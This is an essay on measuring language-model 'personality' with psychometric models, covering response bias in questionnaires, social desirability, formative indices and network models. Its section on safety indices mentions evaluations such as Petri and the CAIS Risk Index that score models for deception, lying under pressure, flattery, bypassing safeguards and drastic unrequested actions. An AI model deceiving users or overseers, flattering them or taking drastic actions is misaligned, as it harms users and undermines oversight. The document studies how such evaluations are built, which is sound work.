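Researchers who study culture disagree about how strictly to apply the condition. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that Welzel, who created an index of emancipative values, rejects strict invariance requirements. Sokolov found that only one part of that index, on pro-choice attitudes, was equivalent across countries, and Meuleman and colleagues argue that ignoring such failures distorts the conclusions. Whoever is right about countries, people and language models differ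 far more than the people of two countries do, so there is less reason to assume that their scores are comparable. But a failure of invariance rules out only the comparison, since a questionnaire could be valid for both language models and people without its scores being on the same scale.

### Differences between respondents and processes within them

Even a reflective model that passes all these tests may describe only differences between respondents. To show why, Borsboom imagines Einstein taking an intelligence test and reaching an item that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein holds the numbers in working memory, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13, and Borsboom can describe all of this without referring to intelligence.

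Borsboom thinks the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent is really a comparison between people. It means that a less intelligent person would have scored lower. He contrasts intelligence with height. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached a higher shelf, and we could show this by giving him platform shoes. Making him taller would have the same effect on his reach as replacing him with a taller person. Nobody has shown that this equivalence holds for intelligence or for most other psychological traits.

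The structure found in a group may not exist in any of its members. Borsboom reports simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person's answers varied over time according to a different factor model, with one factor for one person, two for another, and so on. Yet data from the whole group at a single moment fitted a model with one or two factors very well. Studies of real people have found similar mismatches for the Big Five.

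Borsboom allows that a trait can sometimes serve as shorthand for a process. We can say that the Titanic rusted because it was made of iron, since all iron rusts by the same chemical reaction. The shorthand fails when respondents with the same score reach it in different ways. Two language models might both agree with the item "Start conversations", one because post-training rewarded friendly self-descriptions and the other because its pre-training text contained many sociable narrators.

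A common factor would therefore explain different things depending on who the respondents are. If they are separately trained models, the factor describes differences between developers' products and need not correspond to any quantity the networks compute. The choice of models also matters. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them built on a few pre-trained ones. A factor found in such a collection might mostly reflect differences between a few model families.

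If the models are fine-tuned variants of one original, the factor describes which answers change together when further training changes the weights. An experimenter can then explore what would happen if the original had been more extraverted, by testing it, training it to be more sociable and testing it again. The experimenter would still have to show that the retrained network resembles one that was sociable from the start.

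If each of 1,250 personas counts as a respondent, the differences between them are differences between respondents. But the same network answers as all of them, so these are also changes within a single system as its context varies. A factor found among personas is therefore evidence about how that network's answers vary together, a kind of evidence psychologists seldom have about individual people. As with the actor who plays two roles, the same factor need not distinguish that network from others.

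If a model answers the same prompts repeatedly with fixed weights and temperature, and each item has its own conversation, only the random choice of tokens varies, and it is independent from one conversation to the next. Answers to different items will then be uncorrelated across runs, apart from chance, even if the network has a strong and stable trait. Peereboom and colleagues instead put all the items in one prompt and drew a different temperature for most runs. Both choices can create correlations between items without any trait, though repeating the analysis at fixed temperatures did not produce a sensible set of factors either.

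## What language models' questionnaire answers show

Meyer and colleagues used reverse-keyed items, which traits and response biases affect differently, to find out why 56 language models answer differently from one another. They gave each model 29 scales and tasks. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item IPIP questionnaire, and the other 24 measured willingness to take risks, in some cases through choices between gambles. Response bias accounted for most of the differences between the models, whereas differences between people come mostly from traits.

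### Separating the trait from the response bias

Meyer and colleagues start from a version of the reflective equation in which every item has the same loading, and they add a term for response bias:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is the respondent's bias and εᵢⱼ is the error. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Reversing an item therefore reverses the effect of the trait but not that of the bias.

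Averaging a respondent's answers over many items of the same keying removes most of the error, which leaves

forward mean = θ + b,
reverse mean = 2m − θ + b.

The reverse mean uses the raw answers, before any reverse-scoring. Across a group of respondents, the covariance of the two means is

σ_b² − σ_θ²,

the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together and it is positive. A correlation always has the same sign as the covariance, so its sign shows which of the two varies more.

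If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, the size of the correlation can also be used to estimate how much bias contributes. Each mean then has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², and the correlation ρ is (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²), so the bias's share of the combined variance is (1 + ρ) / 2. That share is zero when ρ is −1 and rises to half, equal to the trait's share, when ρ is zero.

The same two means give estimates for a single respondent. Half their difference, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. Two invented respondents show how this works:

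| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3 + (4.2 − 2.2)/2 = 4.0 | (4.2 + 2.2)/2 − 3 = 0.2 |
| Q | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3 + (4.2 − 4.0)/2 = 3.1 | (4.2 + 4.0)/2 − 3 = 1.1 |

On a test with only forward-keyed items, P and Q both score 4.2. On a test with only reverse-keyed items, after reverse-scoring, P scores 3.8 and Q scores 2.0. P scores as an extravert on both tests, but Q scores as an extravert on the first and an introvert on the second, so Q's result depends on which items the test uses.

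### Results for language models and people

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to the Big Five scales, which have roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. They compared the language models with 20,993 people who took the same questionnaire. The ranges below cover the five traits.

| | 56 language models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reverse means | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
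| Share of variance due to response bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

Five of the language models gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, but the bias share stays above three-quarters. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not" or "don't", which language models often mishandle, and this could also explain the correlations. But when Meyer and colleagues used only the reverse-keyed items without negation, no correlation changed by more than 0.08.

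These shares describe differences between language models, so they depend on how much the models in the sample differ. Suppose a group of models has a standard deviation of 0.2 in extraversion and 0.5 in bias. The bias share is 0.25 / (0.04 + 0.25), or 86%. If the standard deviation in extraversion were 0.6 and nothing else changed, the share would be 41% and the correlation would turn negative, even though extraversion affected each answer exactly as before. Developers train their chatbots to have similar manners, so the models may differ little in their traits. The result therefore leaves open whether a trait affects a language model's answers. But it does show that when two language models get different scores, the most likely reason is a difference in response bias, which undermines most published comparisons of their personalities.

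### How a response bias makes a test look reliable

The same equation explains why biased answers can produce an excellent Cronbach's alpha. After reverse-scoring, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², while two items with opposite keying have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². Suppose that respondents differ only in bias and that items with the same keying correlate at 0.61. Ten forward-keyed items then have an alpha of 0.94. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed, 20 of the 45 pairs correlate at +0.61 and 25 at −0.61. The average correlation is −0.07, so alpha is negative.

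The language models came close to this extreme case. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales and tasks, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Across all 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items. In people, that correlation was −0.41, and the balanced scales remained internally consistent. The pattern in language models persisted under all ten ways of administering the items, which included putting them in one conversation, reversing the order of the options and reading the answers from the network's probabilities.

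Choice tasks were just as vulnerable as self-descriptions. A language model that tends to pick option B will look adventurous if B is always the riskier gamble, and cautious if B is always the safer one. Replacing a questionnaire with a task removes the problem only if the designer also varies which option is riskier.

Contreras analyzed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire that 25 language models answered in March 2026. The forward-keyed extraversion items had an alpha of 0.93, but the alpha fell to 0.17 when the reverse-keyed items were included. The other four scales had alphas between 0.63 and 0.80. Bias may still contribute to these four alphas, since only 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed, but they are higher than one would expect if the models differed only in bias.

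### Earlier factor analyses

Earlier studies had already found signs of the problem in older language models. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues measured what they called agree bias, which is twice the bias term in Meyer and colleagues' equation. It was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average for about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4 was within the human range but more biased than 89% of people. Sühr and colleagues also had each language model answer another Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. None of the three reproduced the five blocks of loadings found in people. Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 in one version of the test, but its fit index for a single factor per trait was only 0.49. GPT-4's fit index was 0.78 and the human figure was 0.79, both below the usual standard.

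Peereboom and colleagues treated repeated runs of one language model as a population and looked for the six traits their questionnaire is meant to measure. In both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. This grouping reflects how the items are worded and scored, and has little to do with their content. They could not analyse a newer version of GPT-4 because its answers to some items never varied. They also showed that average scores alone can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to score higher on honesty and humility, with a correlation of 0.40, whereas in people the correlation was −0.33.

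### More capable language models

Meyer and colleagues tested ten proprietary models in April and May 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The other 46 of the 56 language models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The proprietary models' forward and reverse means also correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open-weight models. The average size of the bias, across the scales and tasks with both kinds of item, was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open-weight ones.

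The corresponding figure for the average human respondent was 0.09. This is a demanding standard, because averaging over thousands of people cancels out opposite biases. Compared with the typical individual, proprietary models were about as biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Some of the most capable chatbots are therefore already within the ordinary human range of bias on some traits, but ten systems are too few to establish how trait and bias compare among them.

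Size alone seems to reduce bias only a little. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased on every trait, but none of the five correlations between size and bias was statistically significant. Proprietary models may be less biased because of how their developers train them after pre-training, but the comparison cannot show this because these models also differ from the open-weight ones in many other ways.

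The bias also appears outside personality tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current language models, including reasoning models, can still have an extreme preference for "yes" or for "no" when answering logic questions. It also describes a correction from earlier research, in which an experimenter measures the preference using an input with no content, then divides it out of the probabilities for real questions. A similar correction could help personality researchers, provided the preference is the same for an input with no content as for a real question.

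### What the bias might be

Sühr and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had taught language models to agree, because the people who rate the replies like agreement. That would push all the models towards "yes", but Meyer and colleagues found that some lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Each model's lean was fairly stable within a questionnaire, so it was not noise, but it carried over less well from questionnaires to choice tasks. Meyer and colleagues did not determine its cause.

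A language model may also choose the answer that makes it look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Reverse-keyed items do not expose this habit, because a respondent who wants to seem kind will agree with kind statements and disagree with unkind ones, as a kind respondent would. Meyer and colleagues' equation therefore counts favourable self-description as part of the trait, so even the 10–19% of the variance that remains after accounting for bias is not necessarily due to the Big Five.

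*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* provides experimental evidence that this habit affects scores. Language models, including GPT-4, answered the same Big Five items either one at a time or many to a prompt. With more items in the prompt, the scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. Contreras puts the largest shift at 1.2 standard deviations. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the context alone changed the apparent personality. Among the model families of that period, which included Claude 3 and Llama 3, the larger and newer models shifted more. Greater capability may therefore strengthen social desirability bias as an alternative explanation for the scores, even as it weakens another.

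*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) objects that researchers often publish questionnaire profiles of language models without measuring how much the models favor socially desirable answers or comparing this effect with the one in people. The omission matters most for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where the desirable answer is also the one a developer would want to be true.

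The largest of these studies also fits this explanation. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires made sense for language models. The original items did not meet their standard, but items adapted for language models could. When they gave the best questionnaire to 244 language models from 49 families, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with the bias shares of 81–90%, because those are fractions of the variance between models, not of the total.

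Zierahn and colleagues did not find the five human personality factors in language models' answers. Four of the factors merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A person can be hard-working and unkind, or kind and anxious, but with correlations this high, such combinations would be very rare in the models' scores. Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models had more socially desirable scores than their base versions. The simplest explanation for both findings is that post-training teaches language models to describe themselves favourably, some more than others, and that the four scales mostly measure how favourably they do so. The correlations alone cannot rule out that the scales measure a general good character that also shows in behaviour.

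### A real common cause can be the wrong one

Language models may well have the common cause that the reflective model requires. If that cause is a stable preference for high numbers, then on the causal theory a forward-keyed extraversion scale is a valid test of that preference, and it would be a mistake to call the result extraversion. Given the alphas above 0.9, the scale might even measure the preference rather precisely.

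The error would have practical consequences. Suppose a company wants a sociable chatbot and chooses the one with the highest extraversion score on a forward-keyed test. If the score reflects a preference for high numbers, the company has selected a chatbot that would also score high on a forward-keyed test of anxiety. If it reflects favourable self-description, the company has at least selected for something related to manners, though the chatbot may show those manners only when answering questionnaires.

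### Whether a missing human structure means a missing trait

Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the traits they looked for may not exist in language models at all. Their data are compatible with that, but inferring that there is no trait from the absence of the human factors also requires assuming that the respondents differed enough for a trait to show up, and that any trait a language model has would be one of the human ones.

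The choice of respondents clearly affects alpha. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) had 11 language models answer a Big Five questionnaire under different personas and obtained average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as in people. When the models' settings varied instead of their personas, GPT-4o Mini gave nearly constant answers and its alphas were close to zero. An analyst who saw only those answers might have concluded that there was nothing to measure. But the high alphas under personas are not strong evidence for a trait, because the persona description specifies what kind of character the model should play, and the scores barely predicted behaviour.

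Contreras tested the assumption about human traits by writing 240 new items about things that language models do, such as giving more background than a user asked for or declining a request that others might accept. The answers of 25 language models produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors had alphas of at least 0.93, reappeared almost unchanged in a second set of runs, and did not match the Big Five. On the items that Contreras kept, forward and reverse answers differed by at most 0.22 points after scoring, so response bias is unlikely to explain all five factors. The boldness and verbosity scales, however, have too few reverse-keyed items to rule it out for those two.

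This refutes the inference as a general rule, since a group of language models can lack the human factors and still differ consistently along other dimensions. It is less clear whether those dimensions are traits. The five-factor model fitted poorly, with an index of 0.65, and 25 language models are few for an analysis of 240 items. Contreras also wrote multiple-choice scenarios on the same themes, in which the language model chose what it would do. The models' rankings on the scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on the rating items, with an average correlation of −0.07. If both formats measured the same trait, the rankings should have roughly agreed. The factors may therefore describe how language models rate statements about themselves.

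In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six characteristics of a personality trait in people: it is internal, lasts over time, holds across situations, distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and aptly describes the person. They review earlier studies and find that language models fully meet none of the six, but for several of these the evidence they cite is mixed or missing. For example, few studies had reported suitable statistics on stability over time. Requiring a trait to distinguish individuals also has an odd consequence, because if every developer trained its chatbots to be equally patient, patience would fail the requirement even though all the chatbots were patient. Zierahn and colleagues allow that language models may have stable characteristics of their own, and suggest strictness in following instructions as a candidate.

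Evidence for stable differences between models also comes from a task that involves no self-description. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten language models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral each word is. They divided the variation in ratings into the consensus about each word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's word-specific departures from these two, and noise. The word-specific departures accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. They were also coherent, because a model's departures on one quality were easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 than from other models' departures.

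Response bias cannot explain this result, because the analysis separates it out before estimating the particular views. The ten language models do differ in how they judge the content of what they read. But a pattern spread over 100,000 words is very different from a single quantity like extraversion, and Kriegmair and Wulff have not yet tested whether it predicts what a language model does outside the rating task.

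## Formative indices: scores built from their components

Even if no single trait lies behind a language model's answers, researchers can choose several behaviours, score each one and combine the scores into a formative index. The standard example in social science is socioeconomic status, which researchers usually build from education, income and occupation. People have high status because they are rich or well educated, and high status alone does not make them so.

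The general equation is

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ,

where η is status, the x's are the scores for education, income and occupation, the γ's are their coefficients and ζ is a residual. The reflective equation gives each answer its own error, but here the only residual belongs to the index itself.

### Causal indicators, composites and plain averages

Bollen and Bauldry (2011) explain in *Three Cs in Measurement Models* that the same equation can describe quite different things. If status means a person's overall standing in society, it is distinct from a salary or a diploma, though both can raise it. Education, income and occupation are then causal indicators of status. A coefficient of 0.5 for income means that one more unit of income, with education and occupation unchanged, raises status by half a unit. The residual covers everything else that affects status, such as a famous surname.

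A ministry might instead define a status score as 0.5 × income + 0.3 × education + 0.2 × occupation. This score is a composite, and it has no residual because it consists entirely of its components. The ministry chooses the weights, which don't describe effects, so they can be unsuitable for a purpose but not false. The components of a composite need not belong to one concept. For example, Bollen and Bauldry describe a researcher who combines age, sex and race to compare their joint influence with that of education.

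A plain average is a composite with equal weights, which researchers often choose for convenience. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, Edwards (2011) points out that even with equal weights, the component with the largest variance can dominate the total. If two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 20 and 5, the first accounts for 94% of the variance in their average.

Every questionnaire total is a composite in this arithmetical sense, including the sum of ten answers on the IPIP extraversion scale. A psychologist with a reflective model treats that sum as an estimate of an underlying trait, whereas under a formative model, extraversion is just the sum.

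### Correlations and missing components

Bollen and Lennox, whose 1991 article drew wide attention to causal indicators, saw no general reason for such components to correlate. Bollen and Bauldry illustrate this with 483 Americans who answered questions about their health in 1991. Having been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year correlated 0.34 with having been in hospital or disabled that year, and 0.01 with having been in hospital or disabled in the four years before. The two questions about being in hospital or disabled correlated −0.23 with each other. Cronbach's alpha for the three items would be about 0.12, yet all three events could plausibly affect how healthy people think they are.

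Bollen and Bauldry also ran the product test on these three items and two general ratings of health. The test rejected a reflective model of all five items, but not a model in which the three events affect perceived health, which in turn affects the two ratings (p = 0.44). They caution that other models might fit equally well, so the choice still depends on what a researcher knows about illness.

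A low alpha is therefore not evidence for or against a formative index. Edwards complains that some researchers find low internal consistency and conclude that their items must be formative, when the items may simply be bad. Meyer and colleagues found alphas near zero for balanced personality scales in language models, but calling those scales formative would not make their scores valid. An index of sociable behaviour needs a correct score for each behaviour, and an answer that reflects a preference for high numbers does not provide one.

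Leaving out a component has different consequences in the two accounts. A nine-item extraversion scale measures the same trait as a ten-item one, but slightly less precisely. If an index of social contact adds up time spent with friends, family, strangers and co-workers, however, dropping co-workers changes what it measures. Someone who talks to colleagues all day but sees few people outside work would then look solitary. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) describes a gradual version of this problem called construct drift, in which researchers delete the components that correlate weakly with the rest and end up with a reliable scale that covers less than its name suggests.

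### Where the weights come from

If nobody sets the weights in advance, researchers have to estimate them. Scores on the components are not enough for this because η is unobserved. Researchers also need at least one outcome that η affects, and at least two to estimate the whole model. The weights can change depending on which outcomes they choose.

Suppose income and education are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. House size correlates 0.6 with income and 0.2 with education, while the number of books in the house correlates 0.2 with income and 0.6 with education. The best weights on income and education are 0.6 and 0.2 for predicting house size, and 0.2 and 0.6 for predicting books. A person one unit above average in income and one below in education gets a status score of +0.4 with the house-size weights and −0.4 with the book weights. The sociologist David Heise warned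 in 1972 that such a construct is simply the composite that best predicts the chosen outcome.

Bollen answers that this should not happen with true causal indicators. If income and education affect house size only by raising status, their effects on house size are βγ₁ and βγ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are their effects on status and β is the effect of status on house size. Their effects on books are also γ₁ and γ₂, multiplied by the effect of status on books. The ratio of income's effect to education's must therefore be the same for every outcome, so ratios of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 show that no single status variable carries the effects on both outcomes. The reasoning is similar to VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test of the reflective model, except that here the arrows run from the indicators to the latent variable.

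In *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007), however, Howell, Breivik and Wilcox conclude that researchers usually cannot detect such errors in practice. Different studies may then give the same name to different constructs.

### Is a formative index a measurement?

Edwards had earlier treated formative measurement as potentially viable, but by 2011 he wanted researchers to abandon it. He argued that a cause must be distinct from its effect. If status consists of income and education, then income is part of status and cannot also cause it. He also argued that a measure is only a score. A person's reported income may be wrong, and reporting an income does not itself raise the person's status. The formative equation has no error term for the individual components, so using it means assuming that every report is exact.

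Edwards also compares an index to a badly written survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Most survey designers would split that question into three, and he sees no sense in doing so and then merging the answers.

*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) replies to seven common criticisms, including several of these. Bollen and Diamantopoulos mainly object that critics fail to distinguish causal indicators from composites. The argument about parts and wholes does seem to apply only to composites, since a person's standing can be distinct from their salary. They also object that critics present problems common to all indicators as unique to causal ones.

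The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Edwards would replace each component score with a latent component, such as actual income, that causes the reported score and also affects status. He accepts that income can cause status and denies only that a report of income can. Where an index is nothing more than its components, he would drop the construct and analyse the components together. Bollen and Bauldry likewise call a composite a convenience. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) nevertheless reports that opinion has gone mostly against formative measurement. Kruasom still describes the dispute as unresolved, and suggests asking whether what is being measured exists beyond the chosen components.

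On the causal theory of validity, neither version is a test of η. Causal indicators affect η rather than being affected by it, and a composite has no separate attribute that could cause the score. Each component can still have a valid test. An index of honesty and restraint could combine a valid test of each, but validity has to be assessed separately for the two tests.

### Indices of language model safety

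Developers and safety organisations already publish formative indices of how language models behave. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reported the scores of eight language models on AIR, a safety benchmark from Stanford. The published average matches the plain mean of four categories. Two of the eight scored as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
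|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Content safety risks | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Societal risks | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.93 |

GPT-5 came first overall by leading in a single category. If content safety counted for more than half of the total and the other three categories shared the rest equally, Claude would have come first. The two orders reflect different judgments about which risks matter, so neither is an error.

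Some categories also influence the average more than others, even though each has a weight of 25%. Across the eight language models, scores for system and operational risks ranged from 0.28 to 0.98, while those for content safety ranged only from 0.51 to 0.88. The system category accounts for 32% of the variance in the averages, and content safety accounts for 18%.

The four categories correlate with one another at 0.88 or more in these eight language models. Differences in how much effort each company put into safety training would produce such correlations even if the models had no general trait of safety. Similarly, for tests of ability, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a proxy for the size of the language model.

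The Future of Life Institute's better-known AI Safety Index assesses companies rather than the character of their products. Its six domains include governance and information sharing (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, comes closer to an index of character. It averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover answering dangerous questions about virology, giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards, overconfidence on difficult exam questions, lying under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful acts in text adventure games. Because the tests are weighted equally, the two set in fictional text worlds make up a third of the index, and overconfidence counts as much as help with virology. A language model could therefore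 get 12 points worse on virology and 12 points better on overconfidence with no change in its overall score. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time, 33.6, but readers can't tell from that score where its remaining risks lay.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has an auditing tool called Petri in which one language model puts another through invented scenarios and a third judges the transcripts. The judge scores deception, flattery and other specific behaviours, and it rates overall "misaligned behavior" directly rather than calculating it from those scores. In the first results that Anthropic published, in October 2025, overall scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Scores for deceiving users, flattery and encouraging delusions were all below about 0.08, so the overall score can't be an average of those three. Any weights are implicit in the judge's ratings, though a researcher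 could estimate them by regressing the overall ratings on the specific ones.

The choice of scenarios also acts as a set of weights. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios and warned that absolute scores depend on how many of them could bring out a given behaviour, a number it called "largely arbitrary". Suppose a language model lies in 40% of the scenarios that tempt it to lie and in no others, and the judge scores each lie as 1 and everything else as 0. If 20 of the 181 scenarios tempt it to lie, its deception score is 0.04. If 60 do, the score is 0.13, although the model is equally dishonest in both cases.

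### Two language models that both score 70

Suppose that a company tests two language models for honesty and for restraint, meaning that they avoid drastic actions nobody asked for. Model A scores 90 on honesty and 50 on restraint, and model B scores 50 and 90. Their totals depend on the weights:

| Weight on honesty | Weight on restraint | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 70 |
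| 70% | 30% | 78 | 62 |
| 30% | 70% | 62 | 78 |

A company that wants a research assistant with no access to tools might reasonably use the second row and choose A. If it wants an agent that can send email and spend money, it might use the third row and choose B. The index is useful here because the company has to state how much honesty it would trade for restraint. The index is also a fair summary for readers who accept the weights.

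The company could also set a threshold, for instance by releasing only language models that score at least 65. With equal weights, A, B and a model C that scores 70 on each component would all pass. An average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, which may be unacceptable if a single drastic action could do serious harm. The company could instead require at least 60 on each component, which would reject A and B and accept C.

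An index can track changes between language models if it is built the same way each time. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Such a comparison is informative when both models face the same scenarios, auditors and judges. Petri's collection grew from 111 scenarios to 181 in its first few months, so a change in score between model versions could come from the tool. Errors in the component scores also carry over to the index. If each component score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the equal-weight index has a standard error of 2.8 and the difference between two models has one of 4, so a lead of 3 points would mean little.

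The index cannot explain its components. A's alignment score of 70 does not explain why A is honest, since B has the same score and is much less honest. There is also no single experiment that tests the effect of raising the index, because a developer could take A from 70 to 75 by adding 10 points of either honesty or restraint, and the two changes would affect A's behavior differently.

For the same reason, if nobody has tested either language model for flattery, a score of 70 alone gives no grounds for expecting it to resist flattering its users. If someone found that honesty predicts resistance to flattery across many language models, that finding would give grounds for expecting A to resist more than B, even though their totals are equal.

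## Network models: behaviours that influence one another

In a network model, a trait consists of behaviours that affect one another. By contrast, a company can add up scores for honesty and restraint without knowing whether either affects the other. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) proposed a network account of human personality in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*. They suggest that people who like people also tend to like parties because disliking people directly makes parties harder to enjoy. The usual explanation is that both come from extraversion.

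In network models, the components of personality are feelings, thoughts and behaviours. Components can depend on one another causally or logically, or because one keeps another in balance, as when a loud weekend makes someone want a quiet Monday. Extraversion emerges from a group of closely connected components rather than causing them, much as a flock emerges from the way its birds fly.

On this account, individual items in an extraversion questionnaire may be valid in the causal sense, although the questionnaire as a whole is not. A woman's answer to "I like people" may well depend on whether she likes people, and if it does, the item is a valid test of that one component.

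### Three behaviours with no common cause

Epskamp and colleagues describe such networks with the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Each particle in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. When this tendency is strong enough, the whole piece can become a magnet. In the psychological version the particles are behaviours, and xᵢ is +1 if a person shows behaviour i and −1 if not. The probability of a whole pattern of behaviours is

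P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number τᵢ is the outside pull towards behaviour i, and the coupling ωᵢⱼ is positive if behaviours i and j tend to match. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a simple example, the three behaviours are talking a lot, liking people and going to parties, with no outside pull and a coupling of 0.5 between every pair. When all three match, each of the three products is +1 and the exponent is 1.5. When one differs from the other two, one product is +1 and two are −1, so the exponent is −0.5.

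| Pattern | How many such patterns | Exponential | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three present, or all three absent | 2 | 4.48 | 0.3556 |
| One differs from the other two | 6 | 0.61 | 0.0481 |

Liking people and going to parties match in the first two patterns and in two of the other six, so they match with probability 0.807 and differ with probability 0.193. Since half of all people show each behaviour, the correlation is the difference between these probabilities, 0.61. The other two pairs have the same correlation. If talking a lot were not in the network, liking people and going to parties would correlate at 0.46. The rest of their correlation comes from influence that passes through talking a lot.

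The network also strengthens outside influences. A pull of 0.2 towards a behaviour with no connections would raise the share of people who show it from 50% to 60%. With the same pull on all three connected behaviours, each share rises to 71%. In larger networks with strong couplings, a small influence can shift the whole system from one state to another. Epskamp and colleagues suggest that it might take the death of a spouse to set off a weakly connected network of depression symptoms, while an annoying phone call might be enough to set off a strongly connected one.

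### The same data and different experiments

A common cause can produce the same correlations. Suppose half of all people are extraverts and half are introverts. Extraverts show each of the three behaviours with probability 0.892, introverts with probability 0.108, and the behaviours have no effect on one another. The probability that someone shows all three is then (0.892³ + 0.108³) / 2, or 0.356, as in the network. The probabilities of the other seven patterns also match, so the two accounts fit questionnaire data equally well.

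This is a simple case of an equivalence that Epskamp and colleagues proved for any Ising network, provided that the latent traits have a particular distribution in the population. A network with equal couplings corresponds to a form of the Rasch model, the measurement model that also fitted Wood's coin tosses. If the couplings are strong, the trait's distribution has two humps instead of the bell curve that psychologists usually assume. But a real trait could also be distributed that way, so finding two humps would not show whether a network or a trait produced the scores.

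The accounts differ in what they predict when someone intervenes. Imagine an employer who makes every member of staff go to parties.

| Share of people who like people | Network | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Among everyone, before the rule | 50% | 50% |
| Among those who already go to parties by choice | 81% | 81% |
| Among everyone, after the rule | 81% | 50% |

If liking people and going to parties affect each other, staff who are forced to go to parties come to like people more. If extraversion is the common cause of both, their liking for people doesn't change, because the rule hasn't made anyone an extravert. The network's figure of 81% depends on the couplings being causal and on the staff having had time to settle into their new habits.

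The experiment is hard to do well with people. Compulsory parties might make staff more extraverted in general, or more resentful, and either would affect the other behaviours directly. Epskamp and colleagues mention that researchers could also tell the accounts apart by changing the strength of a connection, or by measuring the same people very often and looking for the slow recovery from disturbances that networks show near a tipping point. They add that someone could refute the network account directly by identifying the latent variable with a property that can be found independently, such as a shortage of serotonin in depression. They did not expect this to happen in psychology, but it is more realistic for language models, because researchers can read and alter everything a model computes.

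### Objections from personality psychologists

Schimmack and Gere (2012) object, in *The Limited Utility of Network Models*, that network analysis does not test for outside forces that act on behaviour. They use the flock comparison to make the point. Birds also gather because the seasons change, and neuroticism might act on people's behaviour as the seasons act on birds. The objection is fair, but factor analysis has a similar limitation. An outside force that acts on every behaviour at once is a common cause, and the equivalence proof means that factor analysis of the same answers cannot rule out a network either.

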